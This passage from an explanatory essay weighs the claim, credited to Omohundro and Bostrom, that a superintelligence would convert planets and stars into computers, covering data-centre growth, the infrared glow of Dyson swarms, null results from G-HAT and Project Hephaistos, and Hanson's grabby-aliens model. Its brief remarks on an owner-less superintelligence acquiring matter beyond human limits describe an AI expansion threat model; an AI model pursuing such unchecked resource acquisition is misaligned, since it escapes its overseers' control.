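People are already converting matter into computers as fast as they can afford to, and this has not required an AI with that goal. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, guessed in a podcast interview that data centres would cover a lot of the world over time, unless it made more sense to put them in space. That November Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to run AI chips on solar-powered satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. SpaceX described this in its application as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the full power of the Sun.

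Humanity is a long way from using all of the Sun's power. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly 8 × 10^15 times as much, so data centres would have to double their power use 53 times to use all of it. At one doubling every three years, that would take about 160 years.

This construction shows that strong demand for computing can arise from many people with ordinary goals. Companies build to attract customers who want answers, and because they fear that their rivals will build more. An AI that helped run this economy could end up supervising the conversion of an asteroid into computers because its owners had ordered it. The strong claim would then come true for a different reason from the one Omohundro and Bostrom gave.

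People stop building data centres when the centres cost more than they earn. They also need planning permission, and neighbours can object. These limits might not restrain a superintelligence with no owners. A chief executive's guess about covering the world in computers is not good evidence that anyone will do it, because his company gains if investors believe in the demand for them.

### Why a converted star would glow

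If other civilisations have turned planets or stars into computers, we might be able to see the results. A swarm of computers that absorbs a star's light turns nearly all of it into heat, and must radiate that heat into space or keep getting hotter.

The temperature follows from the size of the swarm. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,361 watts of sunlight pass through every square metre. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. If a complete swarm at that distance sends all its heat outwards, then

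T = (1,361 / 5.67 × 10^−8)^(1/4) ≈ 394 kelvin

or about 120°C. The wavelength at which a warm object shines most brightly is about 2,898/T micrometres, which here is 7.4. The Sun itself is brightest at about 0.5 micrometres, in visible light. From far away, a star inside such a swarm would be dim to the eye and bright in the infrared.

A wider swarm is cooler. One 15 or 16 times as wide would be at about 100 kelvin and shine most brightly at 29 micrometres. The main survey that astronomers use for these searches, made by NASA's WISE satellite, covered the whole sky but only at wavelengths up to 22 micrometres, so the searches are best at finding warm swarms.

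These searches also can't show what the energy is used for, because factories, homes and computers all give off heat. A discovery would show that somebody was using a star's power, but astronomers would need other evidence to say that the power was running computronium.

### A hundred thousand galaxies and seven stars

An agent that spread from star to star could cross a galaxy in much less time than galaxies have existed, so if any started early enough, whole galaxies might glow in the infrared. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for such galaxies. Its best-known paper, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith and colleagues, 2015), examined about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data. Some were unusually bright in the infrared, but in no case was the cause clearly artificial.

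Dust makes this search difficult because it absorbs starlight and gives off infrared just as a swarm would, and some galaxies contain a lot of it. The 2015 survey judged galaxies by their infrared colours, so it could rule out only swarms that absorbed more than roughly 50–80% of a galaxy's light.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, found a better way to tell swarms from dust. A swarm removes as much energy from the stars' visible light as it adds in the infrared. Dust does this too, but it also reddens the light from the galaxy's gas, which a swarm need not do. They used published measurements of 129 nearby galaxies at 24 wavelengths to model each one's stars, dust and central black hole together. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms of different sizes to the data. It could detect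 swarms using as little as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies that were no longer forming stars, but they found no swarms in the real data.

They also review two other searches, by Lacki in 2016 and by Huang and colleagues in 2026.

| Search | Galaxies | What it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 | Warm swarms using most of a galaxy's light |
| Lacki | About 3 million | Galaxies entirely enclosed by something almost as cold as empty space |
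| Huang and colleagues | About 20,000 | Waste heat above about 2–3% of the light of a galaxy like ours, leaving out the dustiest galaxies |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | Warm swarms using 4–5% of the light, in the quietest galaxies |

A sample of 129 galaxies is too small to show that such galaxies are very rare. Even if 2.3% of all galaxies had a swarm that the method was certain to detect, a sample of 129 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. Allowing for swarms the method would miss, Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms using a quarter of their starlight.

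An agent could also convert a great deal of matter without exceeding these limits. In a galaxy of 200 billion equally bright stars, 8 billion stars produce 4% of the light. Real stars vary in brightness, and a few very bright ones produce most of a galaxy's light. Lacki has pointed out that small, faint stars are more numerous and last much longer, which would make them a better power supply for a patient agent. An agent that used them could enclose a large share of a galaxy's stars before the galaxy looked very different.

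Single stars in our own galaxy are easier to examine. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searched about five million of them for unusually bright infrared light. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) reported seven candidates in *Project Hephaistos*. All were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. They seemed normal in visible light, but each seemed to give off between 7% and 17% of its energy as extra infrared. Young stars often have dusty discs that produce extra infrared, but these stars didn't look young.

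Later evidence has weakened the case for the candidates. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion compared the candidates' positions with radio surveys and found radio sources very close to three of them, A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves that we can detect, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do. This suggested that the infrared came from galaxies behind the stars.

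The James Webb Space Telescope then observed two of the others, D and E, in images sharp enough to show two objects where WISE had detected one. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that each star has a distant galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from it on the sky. The galaxies produce the extra infrared. A warm swarm around either star would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it would have appeared as part of the star.

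The original team had considered this possibility and thought it could explain only a few of the candidates. The chance that a suitable galaxy lies within one arcsecond of any given star is about one in a million. The team mistakenly multiplied such chances by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But a background galaxy can be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. Multiplying by all five million stars instead gives about six chance alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues warn that this isn't a proper estimate either, because other checks would have removed some of these alignments. Still, they think background galaxies could well explain all seven candidates. A separate study found that the infrared light of most of the candidates is slightly out of line with the star.

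### What does the silence count against?

Nobody has found a converted star, then, and many people take this as evidence that advanced agents don't convert them. How good the evidence is depends on how many advanced agents there have been. Suppose N of them arose near enough, and early enough, for us to see what they did. If each had a probability f of converting stars visibly, and they decided independently, then

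probability of seeing nothing = (1 − f)^N

With ten such agents and f at one half, the chance of an empty sky would be only about 1 in 1,000. The searches therefore count strongly against the view that superintelligences are common *and* usually convert stars. But if N is zero, the sky would be empty whatever the value of f. The strong claim is about f, or what a superintelligence would do if one existed, so it can be true even if nobody has built one yet.

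We don't know N, or even whether life is common. Someone who is confident for other reasons that the galaxy has produced thousands of civilisations should conclude that f is small, or that their agents do it in ways we can't see, such as using only planets or waiting for a colder universe. Someone who thinks we may be alone learns almost nothing about f from the searches.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Robin Hanson and co-authors, 2021) models "grabby" aliens, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet one another. No new civilisation can arise inside a region they already hold. The model has three main settings: how often grabby civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time.

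In the model, when an average grabby civilisation appears, others already control between a third and a half of the universe. This can be consistent with what we see, because light from a civilisation takes time to reach us and a fast-expanding civilisation follows close behind its own light. The table assumes a civilisation that starts a billion light years away. It ignores the expansion of space, which would change the numbers but not the pattern.

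| Speed of expansion | Time between first seeing it and its arrival | Share of the places its light has reached that are still free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 1 billion years | 88% |
| 90% | 110 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

The last column comes from comparing two spheres. After a time t, light from the civilisation fills a sphere of radius ct and the civilisation itself fills one of radius vt, so it controls a fraction (v/c)³ of the places from which anyone could see it. At 99% of the speed of light, that fraction is about 97%. Astronomers can exist only in places that no such civilisation has taken, so most of them see no sign of one. Hanson and his co-authors conclude that grabby aliens, if they exist, must expand very fast.

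They also use the model to explain why we have appeared so early. Many stars will shine for far longer than the universe has existed, so one might expect most civilisations to arise much later than ours. But if grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, civilisations can only arise early, before that happens.

The model can't support the strong claim, because it assumes the behaviour in question. Its aliens by definition expand and transform what they take, but they could be building anything. It also isn't the only explanation of an empty sky, which we would also see if we were the first technological civilisation within view. The model does show that a universe with many star-converting agents can look empty to nearly everyone still able to look.
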